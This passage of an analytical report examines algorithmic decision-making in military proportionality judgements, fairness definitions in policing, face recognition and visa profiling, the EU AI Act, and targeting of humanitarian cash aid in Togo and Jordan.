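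The researchers questioned 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. Everyone read about a country defending itself against an unjustified invasion. In one scenario, the country could bomb the invader's military headquarters, which would have considerable strategic value. In the other, it could bomb a fairly small air base, which would have tactical value. Both targets were beside densely populated areas, the opportunity would probably be gone the next day, and no attack that did less harm would bring the same advantage.

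Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then chose among four answers: the attack was permissible only if it endangered no civilians, it was permissible almost regardless of how many civilians died, it was permissible up to a number of civilian deaths that they had to name, or they could give no reasoned answer. The researchers also varied details that should not matter: the order of the scenarios, whether they described the attack as past or future, and whether they told participants that it would kill about 30 civilians.

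The academics and officers understood the rule in the abstract. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, while the public's answers showed no reliable difference between the targets. But the experts disagreed on the maximum number of deaths to allow. The table gives the median maximum among those who named one, with the range of the middle half of answers in brackets.

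| Group | Headquarters | Air base |
|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 (50 to 500) | 50 (15 to 100) |
| Officers | 50 (30 to 200) | 50 (20 to 100) |
| American public | 47.5 (10 to 100) | 40 (12 to 100) |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics would have accepted no more than 50 deaths, and another quarter would have accepted 500 or more. Only 66 academics and 99 officers named a figure for that target, so the results describe those willing to give one.

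Statman and colleagues proposed that a group agrees reasonably well if the spread of the middle half of its answers is no larger than the median. None of the expert groups met this standard for either target, even after the researchers separated Americans from the rest. Academics outside the United States came closest, with a spread 1.15 times the median for the headquarters. American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times for the same target. The standard is somewhat arbitrary, but a group whose middle half of answers spans a tenfold range would also fail a looser one.

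American academics and officers tended to name higher numbers than their foreign counterparts. Academics' fields and officers' combat experience made no real difference. There was weaker evidence of bias than of disagreement. The order of the scenarios had some effect on academics, and the past or future wording had some effect on the public, but neither effect was strong. Officers showed no effect from either.

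In a response published with the study, the legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer attributes part of the disagreement to the vagueness of the rule and to conflicting moral intuitions. He also suspects that participants had different ideas of how much the attack would achieve. Under the planning tool's score, the largest number of deaths a person would accept is the advantage divided by w. If one person answers 50 and another 500, they may differ tenfold on the worth of a civilian's life or only on the worth of a headquarters, since the phrase "considerable strategic value" is vague enough to allow either explanation.

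Kremnitzer suggests expressing the advantage in lives saved wherever possible, which would help to separate the two explanations but probably not remove the disagreement. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon (2016), found that legal experts' proportionality judgements depended on their policy preferences as well as on the facts of the case.

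### Learning the judgement from experts

A developer could still collect such answers and train a model on them, but the result would depend heavily on technical choices that look harmless. Training that minimises squared error pushes a model towards the average answer, while training that minimises absolute error pushes it towards the median. For the headquarters, the officers' median was 50 deaths and their average was 11,448, probably because a single officer wrote something like a million. An engineer who chose squared error, the more common method, could therefore multiply the permitted deaths by more than 200 without intending to make a moral decision.

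Removing the outlier would not settle whose answers to use. A model trained on American officers would permit more deaths than one trained on Israeli officers, and the data don't show which group is right. In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Sulitzeanu-Kenan says of the coefficient linking military value to permitted deaths: "Nobody can actually say what this number should be". Records of real strikes would not solve the problem either, since they show what commanders approved but not whether they should have approved it.

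Developers could honestly train a model to report where experts disagree. For the headquarters, at least three-quarters of the officers who named a number would have permitted a strike expected to kill 20 civilians, and at least three-quarters would have rejected one expected to kill 250. Reporting this would give a commander some information. Between 30 and 200 deaths, however, the model would mostly report that officers disagree, and according to Statman and colleagues, the real dilemmas often lie between the extremes.

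### Whether software should make the judgement

Opponents of delegating the decision can argue that if the law does not specify w and experts do not agree on it, no test could show that a machine had the right value, and whoever chose the value would have decided thousands of cases without looking at any of them. *In Bello Proportionality*, a follow-up to the experiment by the same researchers, questions whether experts can give practical guidance on these numbers. It suggests approaching proportionality through virtue ethics, which judges conduct by the character it expresses. On that approach, how a commander deliberates is part of what makes the decision acceptable, and a score calculated in advance leaves out that deliberation.

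Supporters of automation can reply that no test shows a human commander to be right either. The experiment strengthens their argument, because if one officer would stop at 30 deaths and another at 200, whether a family survives may depend on who is on duty. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan also note that soldiers usually become more permissive in wartime, when force seems necessary to protect their own side. A value of w fixed in peacetime would stay the same, and parliaments and courts could dispute it, whereas a commander's intuition is hard to inspect.

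But consistency is only useful if the chosen w is tolerable. Statman and colleagues observe that experts can agree on a mistake. A government that set w too low would repeat its mistake in every strike, with no reluctant officer to refuse. People who want more targets could also use pressure to get w lowered. And if a government published w, an enemy could work out how many civilians to keep near a headquarters to make it immune from attack.

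An army could also make these decisions more consistent while leaving them to officers. Software could compare a proposed strike with earlier ones and alert a senior officer when the expected civilian harm was unusually high for the kind of target. This would help identify an officer who permits 200 deaths where colleagues stop at 30. It would be less useful if the whole army had become too permissive, because excessive harm would then look normal.

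The legal scholar Amichai Cohen, who also responded to the study, thinks it is a mistake to look for a number. In his view, the rule protects civilians mainly by obliging commanders to gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, give warnings where possible, leave the decision to the person who knows most, and investigate afterwards. He says that in the few cases where international courts have convicted someone of a disproportionate attack, the attackers had not taken all precautions, and that no court has convicted anyone for excess alone. Such duties are much easier to write into software than w, since a program can check whether someone has filed a casualty estimate or considered a warning.

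Checking that commanders completed each step would not show whether they did so carefully. A commander could also complete every step and still order an attack that kills 300 people to destroy a truck. Statman and Sulitzeanu-Kenan would keep the ban on excessive harm for cases this clear, where experts agree. They accept that courts will rarely be able to convict anyone in other cases.

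## Equal treatment in policing, border and asylum systems

Testers can check for discrimination by comparing how often software wrongly flags people in different groups. This makes non-discrimination look easier to turn into a formula than proportionality, which requires weighing lives against the value of a target such as a bridge. However, there are several reasonable formulas for non-discrimination, and a system can rarely satisfy all of them.

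### Three ways to define equal treatment

Suppose software flags travellers for questioning. Let Y = 1 mean that a traveller is a true case, such as a smuggler, let F = 1 mean that the software flags the traveller, and let G be the traveller's group. A border agency could require any of these conditions for groups A and B:

- Equal false positive rates: the software flags the same share of innocent people in each group, so P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = B).
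- Equal detection rates: it flags the same share of true cases, so P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 1, G = B).
- Equal meaning of a flag: the same share of flagged people are true cases, so P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = B).

Suppose the software screens 1,000 people from each group. In both groups, it detects 80 percent of the true cases and half of its flags are correct, so it meets the last two conditions.

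| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True cases | 200 | 100 |
| Cases detected | 160 | 80 |
| Innocent people flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Innocent people in total | 800 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 8.9% |

An innocent member of group A is more than twice as likely to be flagged as an innocent member of group B. Each correct flag comes with one wrong flag, and group A has twice as many correct ones. Rearranging the earlier formula for the share of correct flags, here called v, gives the false positive rate in terms of the detection rate d and the share of true cases π:

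f = d × π/(1 − π) × (1 − v)/v.

If d and v are the same for both groups, the group with the higher π must have the higher f.

Developers could try to equalize the two groups' false positive rates. To lower group A's rate to 8.9 percent without missing more cases, they would need a more accurate model for that group. That model would wrongly flag only 71 people in group A, so 69 percent of its flags there would be correct, and an officer would have reason to take them more seriously than flags in group B. Developers could instead raise group B's rate to 20 percent, but this would wrongly flag another 100 people.

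*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) derives this formula and concludes that when groups have different shares of true cases, and a flag is equally likely to be correct in each group, the groups must have unequal false positive rates or unequal detection rates, unless no flag is ever wrong. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a related result for scores. It sets three conditions: a score means the same probability in each group, true cases have the same average score in each group, and so do people who are not true cases. All three can hold only if the data allow perfect prediction or the groups have equal shares of true cases, and they can nearly hold only if one of those situations nearly holds. The proof applies to any way of assigning scores, so having officers assign them instead would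 not avoid the conflict.

Both papers respond to a dispute about COMPAS, software that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. The software's maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were true of the data, which came from Broward County, Florida. Because 51 percent of black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants there reoffended, only perfect software could have satisfied both sides.

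### Choosing between the conditions

The proofs do not show which condition to give up. A good place to start is to ask who suffers from a mistake. Chouldechova shows that when a flag leads to a penalty, unequal false positive rates result in unequal penalties for innocent people. If a flag delayed a visa by 30 days, innocent members of group A in the example would wait an extra six days on average, and those of group B 2.7. An agency that wanted to prevent this difference would equalise false positive rates.

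Different fairness conditions suit other uses. If an asylum agency uses software to find torture survivors who need special care, the people it misses suffer most, so it matters more that the software detects survivors at the same rate in every group. An officer deciding whether to act on a flag needs flags to be equally reliable for every group. The cost-ratio rule for setting thresholds does not resolve the conflict between these conditions, because it applies one cut-off to everyone and generally leaves the groups with unequal error rates.

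These conditions also compare groups only with each other, so software that wrongly flagged half of the innocent people in every group would have equal false positive rates.

### Face recognition errors by group

Differences between groups in the share of true cases do not justify using software that recognises some faces less well. Better engineering can fix this problem, and British tests published in 2025 found the problem and an apparent remedy.

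British police search the Police National Database, which holds more than 19 million custody photographs, for faces that resemble a suspect's. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the Cognitec software the police used and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). It photographed 401 volunteers, mostly from acting agencies, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody photographs. The volunteer's own photograph was in the database for some searches but not for others, where any match above the threshold was therefore false. The table gives the results in percent.

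| Threshold | Detected: white | Asian | Black | False positives: white | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.3 | 97.9 | 86.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 96.9 | 99.2 | 96.8 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.80 | 98.7 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 0.04 | 4.0 | 5.5 |
| 0.70 | 99.7 | 100 | 99.8 | 11.6 | 43.7 | 51.0 |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software produced false matches in 9.9 percent of searches for black women and 0.4 percent for black men, a difference that is not visible in the combined figure for black volunteers. Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed the false matches but made detection rates unequal between groups, so the choice of threshold also determined whether the police would accept unequal false match rates or unequal detection rates.

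The campaign group Liberty told a parliamentary committee that the software was 100 times more likely to produce a false match for Asian faces than for white ones, according to a letter published by the UK Parliament. That ratio compares false match rates of 4.0% for Asian faces and 0.04% for white faces. The lower rate probably comes from a single false match, since its standard error is as large as the rate itself, so the true ratio could be much smaller or larger. The gap of about four percentage points is much better supported.

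In these searches, a false match can make a suspect of an innocent person whose photograph is in the database. The laboratory estimated who would be falsely matched if the people searched for had the same mix of race and sex as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.70, black women would be 9 percent of the wrong top candidates, although they account for about 1 percent of the arrests used in the estimate. White men would be 29 percent of the wrong candidates, although they account for 69 percent of the arrests. The estimate also shows that the mix of people searched for can matter more than the software's bias. If each group were searched for equally often, white men would be only 4 percent of the wrong candidates.

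Police had a reason to prefer lower thresholds. Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that forces successfully lobbied to use the biased system after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. The Information Commissioner's Office, which regulates data protection, said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias until shortly before publication. Cognitec replied that the police were using an old version of its software and that upgrades had significantly reduced the bias, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*.

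The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has bought a replacement from another company, Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm* (2025), this software made no mistakes for any group at thresholds between 3052 and 3981 on its own scale. With such perfect prediction, all the fairness conditions can hold together. Outside that range, results differed between groups. At 7727, it detected 97.4 percent of Asian volunteers, 95.2 percent of white ones and 92.5 percent of black ones.

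A perfect result on this test does not guarantee one in police work. The test photographs were generally good, while a suspect's image may come from a poor security camera. The national database is also about 100 times larger than the one in the test, and each extra photograph adds another chance of a false match. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* shows this effect in tests of live recognition software from a third company, Corsight, where the false positive rate rose from 1 in 57,000 with a watchlist of 1,800 people to 1 in 5,700 with 18,000. The original test's result of no false matches in about 3,900 searches is compatible with a true rate of up to 1 in 1,300. If that rate also grew in proportion to the size of the database, as many as one search in 13 could produce a false match. This is an upper limit rather than a forecast,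 but only a test on the full database could rule it out.

### Live face recognition

The Metropolitan Police set its live cameras to a threshold of 0.64 at Wood Green, but this figure is not comparable with those above because the software is different. The BBC reports that eight of the ten people whom the force's cameras falsely matched between September 2024 and September 2025 were black, which raises a separate question about equal treatment. Officers did not stop four of the ten.

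The sample is only ten people, but chance is an unlikely explanation. Even if 40 percent of the people walking past the cameras were black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve black people in only about one year in 80. The software may be biased, or the cause may be the watchlist, because false matches tend to link people who look alike. If most people on the list were black, even unbiased software would be more likely to falsely match black passers-by. The police could distinguish between these explanations by publishing the make-up of their watchlists and estimating that of the crowds.

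Tests of Corsight's software used thresholds of 63, 55 and 50. According to Science and Technology in Policing's *Fairness and Accuracy of Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition Algorithm*, differences between groups were not statistically significant at 55 and 63. This does not show that the groups had no differences, because when false matches are as rare as 1 in 5,700, a test needs a very large number of searches to detect even a doubling of the rate for one group.

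The National Institute of Standards and Technology runs the main American tests. IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced in August that its software had achieved top performance in the institute's latest identification benchmark. Software can lead such a ranking and still make most of its few errors on one group, so a buyer would also need the error rates for each group.

A mistaken facial recognition alert can have serious consequences even without an arrest. South West Londoner reports that officers held Shaun Thompson for 30 minutes after a false match, demanded his fingerprints and threatened to arrest him, although he showed them several identity documents. He brought a legal challenge. According to a motion in the London Assembly's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the High Court has recently confirmed that the force's policy complies with human rights law.

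### Risk profiles for Dutch visas

The Dutch foreign ministry uses software to decide how closely officials should examine applications for short visits to the Schengen area, a group of European countries with no routine checks at their shared borders. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper NRC revealed that the ministry had been using the software since 2015 and had profiled millions of applicants by characteristics such as nationality, gender and age.

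The most detailed account is SigmaRed Technologies' *Report on Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2024), an audit that the ministry commissioned. The software forms groups of at least 200 past applications that share several characteristics, such as nationality, purpose of travel and place of application. For each group, it uses the share of applications that officials refused and the "hit rate", which is based on reports from partner agencies. These reports can concern people who claimed asylum after receiving a visa or stayed illegally, according to a minister's answers published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament.

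A group becomes a risk profile if its hit rate is above 5 percent, or if its hit rate is between 1 and 5 percent and its refusal rate is above 16 percent. Groups with low rates become "opportunity" profiles. The software compares each new application with these profiles and with records about the applicant and any sponsor or employer, then recommends a fast, regular or intensive examination. The rules are fixed and do not adjust themselves, but past data determine how they classify each group.

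An official makes the final decision and must cite a ground from the EU's visa rules to refuse a visa, so the ministry calls the software's impact "minimal" in the Dutch Algorithm Register's *Information Supported Decision*. But applications in the intensive track took a median of 13 days, compared with six in the fast track. NL Times reports that the ministry's data protection officer urged it in 2022 to immediately stop profiling applicants, and that the Dutch privacy regulator later summoned the foreign minister to explain the system.

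The government's legal defence relies on a February 2023 judgment of the Hague Court of Appeal. As the government summarises it in a reply published by the Tweede Kamer, distinguishing by nationality in a risk assessment is not in itself discrimination if nationality is relevant to making the right visa decision. On that reading, the legal test is whether nationality helps to predict something, which is close to requiring that a flag indicate the same level of risk for every nationality. This test gives less protection to an honest applicant whose compatriots have often overstayed their visas.

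Miller (2019), in *Machine Learning, Ethics and Law*, objects to similar profiling in policing. He argues that the state has no right to look for wrongdoing by citizens whose own conduct has given no reason for suspicion. He is answering the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who considers profiling inevitable and largely unobjectionable. Schauer cites a traveller named Sokolow, whom officials searched because he fitted the profile of a drug courier. They found drugs, and a court upheld the search. Miller's argument applies less directly to visas, since a state may question any foreigner who asks to enter. He also objects that when a machine has learned the profile, both police and citizens may not know why it makes someone a suspect. Dutch officials could read their simple rules, but applicants did not know that the rules existed.

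### What the audit measured

SigmaRed Technologies reported no disproportionate discrimination by age or marital status, or between men and women overall. Yemeni was the only nationality that failed SigmaRed's test. Yemenis were overrepresented in risk profiles relative to their refusal rate, and made up about 0.12 percent of applications.

This result depends on how the auditors defined fairness. They ruled false positive rates "inadmissible" on the grounds that the software only sorts applications and makes no predictions that could be wrong. But an applicant who waits an extra week, then visits and leaves as promised, has still been harmed by a false positive. The ministry could estimate how often this happened to each nationality from the visitors who received visas and caused no later hits. It could not do the same for people it refused, because nobody knows what they would have done.

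The auditors compared the share of each group that had a risk profile with the group's refusal rate. In their example, 20 percent of men from Asia have a risk profile and officials refuse 2 percent, a ratio of ten. If the figures rise to 22 and 2.2 percent, the ratio is still ten and the software counts as fair. The test can detect software that exaggerates differences in past refusals, but it rests on the assumption that the refusals themselves were justified. Adjusting for refusal rates reduced the average disparity ratio across nationalities from 4.1 to close to 1, where 1 means equality.

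The auditors also examined whether the recommendations influenced officials. After they adjusted for applicants' characteristics, an opportunity profile was associated with an increase of 87 percentage points in the chance of approval. An effect that large would contradict the description of the advice's impact as "minimal", but the estimate is doubtful because the software builds its profiles from largely the same characteristics, which leaves few similar applicants with different profiles to compare. The auditors accepted that they had not shown causation and recommended an experiment, although elsewhere they wrote as if the software had no causal role.

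### How past decisions return to the model

If recommendations influence refusals, the software helps produce the data used to build its next profiles. The auditors warned of such a loop. It can arise even if officials are not prejudiced.

Suppose 20 percent of applications from each of two countries contain a defect that would justify refusal, and both countries have a hit rate of 2 percent. An ordinary examination finds 70 percent of the defects and an intensive one finds 90 percent. If the first country starts in the intensive track, its refusal rate is 18 percent, which keeps it above the 16 percent cut-off. The second country is in the regular track, so its refusal rate is 14 percent and it never reaches the cut-off. Every year the data seem to confirm a difference between the countries, although their applicants are equally reliable.

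A dispute about applicants from Suriname shows how hard it is to judge equal treatment from outside. Officials apparently refused 17.4 percent of them in 2022, up from 5.5 percent in 2017, according to Computable's *Minister Hoekstra op matje bij AP om algoritme* (2023). The minister blamed incomplete applications, while NRC reported that the software was sending many Surinamese applications for intensive examination. Both could be true, because officials find more missing documents when they examine applications more closely.

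Arrest records create the same difficulty for police. Kleinberg and colleagues describe reoffending in their court example as a future arrest, so a person who reoffends without being caught counts as law-abiding. If groups A and B each contain 200 offenders, but police catch all of those in group A and only half of those in group B, the records will show 200 cases for group A and 100 for group B. Suppose also that being flagged makes no difference to the chance of being caught. The 80 recorded cases among group B's 160 flags would then be only half of the offenders flagged, so all 160 people flagged would be offenders. Flags that are equally reliable according to the records would therefore be right every time in group B and half the time in group A.

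Agencies can break the loop by intensively examining a small random sample of applications from every group, whatever the software recommends. This would show how often each group's applications have defects when officials examine them equally closely. Some blameless people would wait longer, but the burden would fall on all nationalities alike.

### What the EU AI Act bans and regulates

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans some uses of AI and imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk. The following bans have applied since February 2025. Police may not rely solely on a person's profile or personality traits when using AI to predict whether they will commit a crime. Nobody may build face recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. The Act also bans using biometric data to infer a person's race, religion or sexual orientation,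 with an exception for some police work.

EU law allows police to use live face recognition in public only to find missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must also allow it, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. A deployment like the one at Wood Green, which had more than 17,000 people on its watchlist, would be hard to fit within these limits, but they do not apply in Britain because it has left the EU.

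High-risk uses include searching recorded images for a face and, where the ban does not apply, using software to assess the risk that someone will offend. At borders, they include software that assesses whether a traveller poses a security, health or irregular migration risk, or helps officials examine visa, residence or asylum applications. Developers of these systems must manage risks, examine their data for bias that could lead to discrimination, and allow for human oversight. The Act does not specify which fairness condition a system must meet, so developers and agencies have to choose.

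These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). Police, border and asylum systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products such as machinery has until 2 August 2028.

The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a company operates them. An EU army could therefore use software like Lavender without meeting any of these requirements. If police used the same software for ordinary law enforcement, the Act would apply to that use.

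The Act's treatment of the Dutch visa software is less clear. The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) reported that an inventory had found no high-risk AI and one "impactful" algorithm, which its visa directorate had already published. The Act lists AI that helps officials examine visa applications as high-risk, and its exemption for preparatory work does not cover software that profiles people. The ministry presumably does not consider its rules to be AI, since the Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules that only people have defined. People chose the 16 percent cut-off, but past refusals determine which nationalities exceed it. If the ministry's classification is correct, an agency can avoid the Act's duties by using a cruder method with the same feedback loop.

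## Allocating humanitarian aid and protection

When software that decides who receives aid makes mistakes, they usually hurt the people it misses, unlike the mistakes of border software, which usually hurt people who are wrongly flagged. Under the principle of impartiality, agencies should help people according to need alone. Agencies that cannot afford to help everyone in need rank people by need and fund aid in that order until the money runs out.

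### From need to a cut-off

An agency must first define need. One family may have been poor for years, another may have lost its house last week, and a third may have a sick child. How the agency ranks them depends on whether it measures wealth, recent losses or health. It must also decide whether to assess households or individuals.

The agency then needs a proxy, since few poor families have payslips. The usual method is a proxy means test, which estimates a household's income or spending from things that are easier to check, such as its roof, animals and members' schooling. Developers survey some households in detail, fit a model to the answers and use it to predict income or spending for the rest. The agency ranks households by the prediction, sets the cut-off according to its budget and hears appeals from those it refused.

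Suppose 10,000 households apply for 2,000 grants, and 2,000 of them are in greatest need. If a model selects 1,200 of the households in greatest need, its exclusion error, the share of qualifying households that are not selected, is 800 out of 2,000, or 40 percent. The inclusion error, the share of grants that go to other households, is also 40 percent, because there are as many grants as households in greatest need. A lottery would select about 400 of the households in greatest need, for an exclusion error of about 80 percent.

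The budget affects these figures as much as the model does. With 1,000 grants, even a perfect model would exclude half of the households in greatest need. With 4,000 grants, a model that identified 1,700 of these households would have an exclusion error of 15 percent, although 2,300 grants would go to households in less need.

The budget sets the cut-off for aid, whereas a threshold for attacks or arrests should reflect how much harm each kind of error does. If the budget covers 2,000 households, the one ranked 2,001st gets nothing, even if it is just as poor as the one ranked 2,000th. When the scores are too imprecise to separate households near the cut-off, an agency could draw lots among them or pay smaller grants to more of them.

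Appeals cost money as well. If half of the 800 wrongly refused households appeal, along with a tenth of the other 7,200, the agency receives 1,120 appeals, of which 400 are justified. If it has already committed all 2,000 grants, it can pay a successful appellant only by taking a grant from someone else, so it has to hold some grants back and make the first cut-off stricter. It will not hear from the 400 wrongly refused households that do not appeal.

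### Togo's phone-based cash programme

The West African country of Togo launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi in April 2020, after lockdowns had stopped many people from working. People registered by mobile phone and received roughly $10 every two weeks through mobile money. At first the government paid informal workers around the capital, whom it identified from a voter register that listed occupations. It then wanted to reach the rural poor, but it had no register of household wealth.

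In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped design and evaluate this expansion. They used wealth estimates based on satellite images to rank Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative areas, and the government chose to focus on the poorest 100. To rank people within those cantons, the team surveyed 8,915 phone subscribers and linked their answers to their phone records. They trained a model to predict poverty from patterns of calls, movement and mobile payments, then used it to score every subscriber in the country. The budget covered 29 percent of the people who registered in the eligible cantons.

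The evaluation measured what share of the poorest 29 percent each method would have missed in the rural programme and in a simulated national one. The table gives these exclusion errors in percent.

| Method | Rural programme | National simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Phone records with machine learning | 53 | 50 |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61 | 55 |
| Poorest cantons first | 67 | 52 |
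| Lowest spending on calls and texts first | 68 | 60 |
| Poorest occupation first (farm workers) | 59 | 48 |
| Informal workers first | 78 | 76 |
| Random choice | 70 | 71 |
| Index of household assets | 70 | 46 |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | no data | 40 |
| Proxy means test | no data | 37 |

The phone model was the best available method for the rural programme, yet it missed more than half of the poorest people. In the national simulation, putting farm workers first did slightly better than the phone model. Togo could not use the asset index, the scorecard or the proxy means test in 2020 because they require a household register, which it did not have. The comparison also favoured the proxy means test because the researchers built and tested it on the same survey. In practice, such tests become less accurate as they age.

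The two columns use different definitions of poverty. The national simulation used household spending, which surveyors had measured in person. The rural phone survey did not measure spending, so the researchers used a proxy means test as the "truth" for both training and testing. That test explained only about 48 percent of the variation in spending across the country. The 53 percent error therefore measures how far two proxies disagree, and the error against actual spending could be different.

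Aiken and colleagues also checked for unequal treatment. The phone model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men, and they found no significant exclusion errors for particular ethnic groups, religions, age groups or types of household, although accuracy varied slightly. Every method gave some groups more or fewer places than their poverty justified, and the geographic methods had the largest gaps.

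However, these checks covered only people with phones. In the 2018–2019 survey, 71 percent of rural men owned a phone, compared with 33 percent of rural women. People often shared phones and could use one phone to register several SIM cards, so the gap in access was probably smaller than the gap in ownership. Even so, a model can treat men and women equally within its data while the programme reaches fewer women.

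Registration was also an obstacle. Only about 40 percent of eligible people tried to register, and 72 percent of those who tried succeeded. If these steps were independent of each other and of the model's errors, about 14 percent of the poorest eligible people would have registered and been selected by the model. A perfect model would have raised this to only 29 percent. These figures are rough because the obstacles overlap, but they suggest that radio announcements and an easier registration menu could have helped about as much as better machine learning. But with a fixed budget, more registrations would have meant more refusals.

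### Ageing models and simpler methods

The Togo model lost accuracy quickly. When either the model or the phone data were about 18 months out of date, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10 to 14 percent. Aiken and colleagues note that this loss was nearly as large as the phone model's advantage over geographic targeting. An agency that cannot afford regular new surveys might therefore do about as well with geographic targeting.

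Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data*, later ran comparable tests in Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire, Malawi and Togo. Across the four countries, the correlation between predicted and surveyed values, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship, ranged from 0.20 to 0.59 for household assets, from 0.09 to 0.54 for spending, and from 0.04 to 0.17 for food security. Phone records can therefore help an agency find people who have been poor for a long time, but they are almost useless for finding people who are hungry now, which is what many emergency programmes most need to do.

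Accuracy also fell when the people being ranked were more alike. In Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, predictions were 20 to 70 percent more accurate for the whole country than for only its urban or only its rural residents. This is compatible with the earlier finding that phone data were most useful in the poorest rural cantons, because every method does worse among similar people, but a map loses even more of its value when nearly everyone lives in a poor village.

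*Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports that a model for an Afghan anti-poverty programme improved when researchers combined phone records with survey answers. It also warns that where few people own phones, the most marginalised people may be missing from the data.

Satellite images avoid this problem, since they cover households without phones, but they are less precise. *What Would it Cost to End Extreme Poverty?* (2026) simulates payments that would reduce Togo's poverty rate to 1 percent. Using satellite images to set the amounts cost 24 percent less than paying everyone the same, but 18 percent more than using survey answers. The images save the expense of a questionnaire, but that expense is small compared with the payments. Satellite and phone data are therefore most useful when there is no time to survey people or no safe way to reach them.

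### Jordan's cash transfer algorithm

Jordan's programme is permanent and much larger, and it has attracted more criticism. The National Aid Fund, a government agency, launched it in 2019 with World Bank support. Its official name is now the Unified Cash Transfer Program, but most people still call it Takaful.

Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023) explains how the fund selects households. The fund first checks basic conditions, such as whether a Jordanian citizen heads the household and whether it is below the official poverty line. It then estimates each household's income and wealth from 57 indicators, using data from 37 government agencies and an application form, and enrols the poorest households until the places are full. Enrolled households receive 40 to 136 dinars ($56 to $192) a month. It is unclear whether the algorithm uses machine learning or weights that officials chose.

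Human Rights Watch objects to several of the indicators. Higher electricity use can make a household look richer, but poor families often use more because they live in badly insulated flats and cannot afford to replace old appliances. Owning an old car lowers a family's chances of qualifying even if the family needs it to fetch water. The algorithm counts only Jordanian members of a household, and Jordanian women generally cannot pass their citizenship to their children. A Jordanian woman with a foreign husband and three children therefore usually counts as living alone, which makes her less likely to qualify and limits her to the minimum payment if she does.

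The fund replied that no single indicator excludes a family, except owning a car less than five years old or a business worth at least 3,000 dinars ($4,231). It also said that about a quarter of recipients own cars. This weakens the complaint about old cars but does not show that the penalty for owning one is the right size. For mixed-nationality families, the fund pointed to a separate Islamic charity fund that does not require a national identity number. Human Rights Watch answered that the charity fund helps few people and pays little. Unlike the other indicators, the household rule follows from a legal distinction between men and women, so more accurate data would not correct it.

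The application form can distort the data too. Applicants told Human Rights Watch that the website rejected forms on which their expenses exceeded their income. The fund said it allows a gap of about 20 percent and introduced the limit because many people had claimed high expenses and no income. Ten applicants said they had raised their stated income or lowered their stated expenses so that the form would be accepted. One man who had lost his job entered an income of 300 dinars. The algorithm uses the stated income when it is higher than the algorithm's estimate, so an applicant who exaggerates his income to submit the form may drop in the ranking.

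The fund declined to publish its full list of indicators and their weights, saying that they were for internal use and constantly changing. Some secrecy is defensible, since people adapt to a proxy they know about. One activist had six or seven of his neighbours' cars registered in his name to help them qualify. But an applicant who does not know why she ranked low cannot write a useful appeal. The fund could show each family the data it holds on them without publishing the weights. Families could then correct errors, such as a record that still lists a car they sold last year, and the fund would reveal little about how to manipulate the score.

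The fund received about 100,000 appeals between January and October 2022. Its call centre had 13 operators for almost 30,000 calls a month, or roughly 100 calls per operator per working day. The fund reported a response rate of 98 percent, but this rate does not measure how many mistakes it corrected. In a 2020 survey, 75 percent of applicants did not know that they could give feedback or complain about registration.

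Human Rights Watch interviewed 36 people or families who had applied for Takaful, and many could only guess why the fund had refused them. Such interviews can show how a rule causes harm but not how often. The World Bank called Takaful one of Jordan's "most redistributive and cost-effective" anti-poverty programmes. According to the Jordanian government, a simulation by World Bank staff showed that the method approximates household poverty well. The programme's exclusion error would best settle the dispute, but neither side had made it public when Human Rights Watch published its findings. Human Rights Watch was still asking for that figure and for the results of an evaluation due in July 2023.

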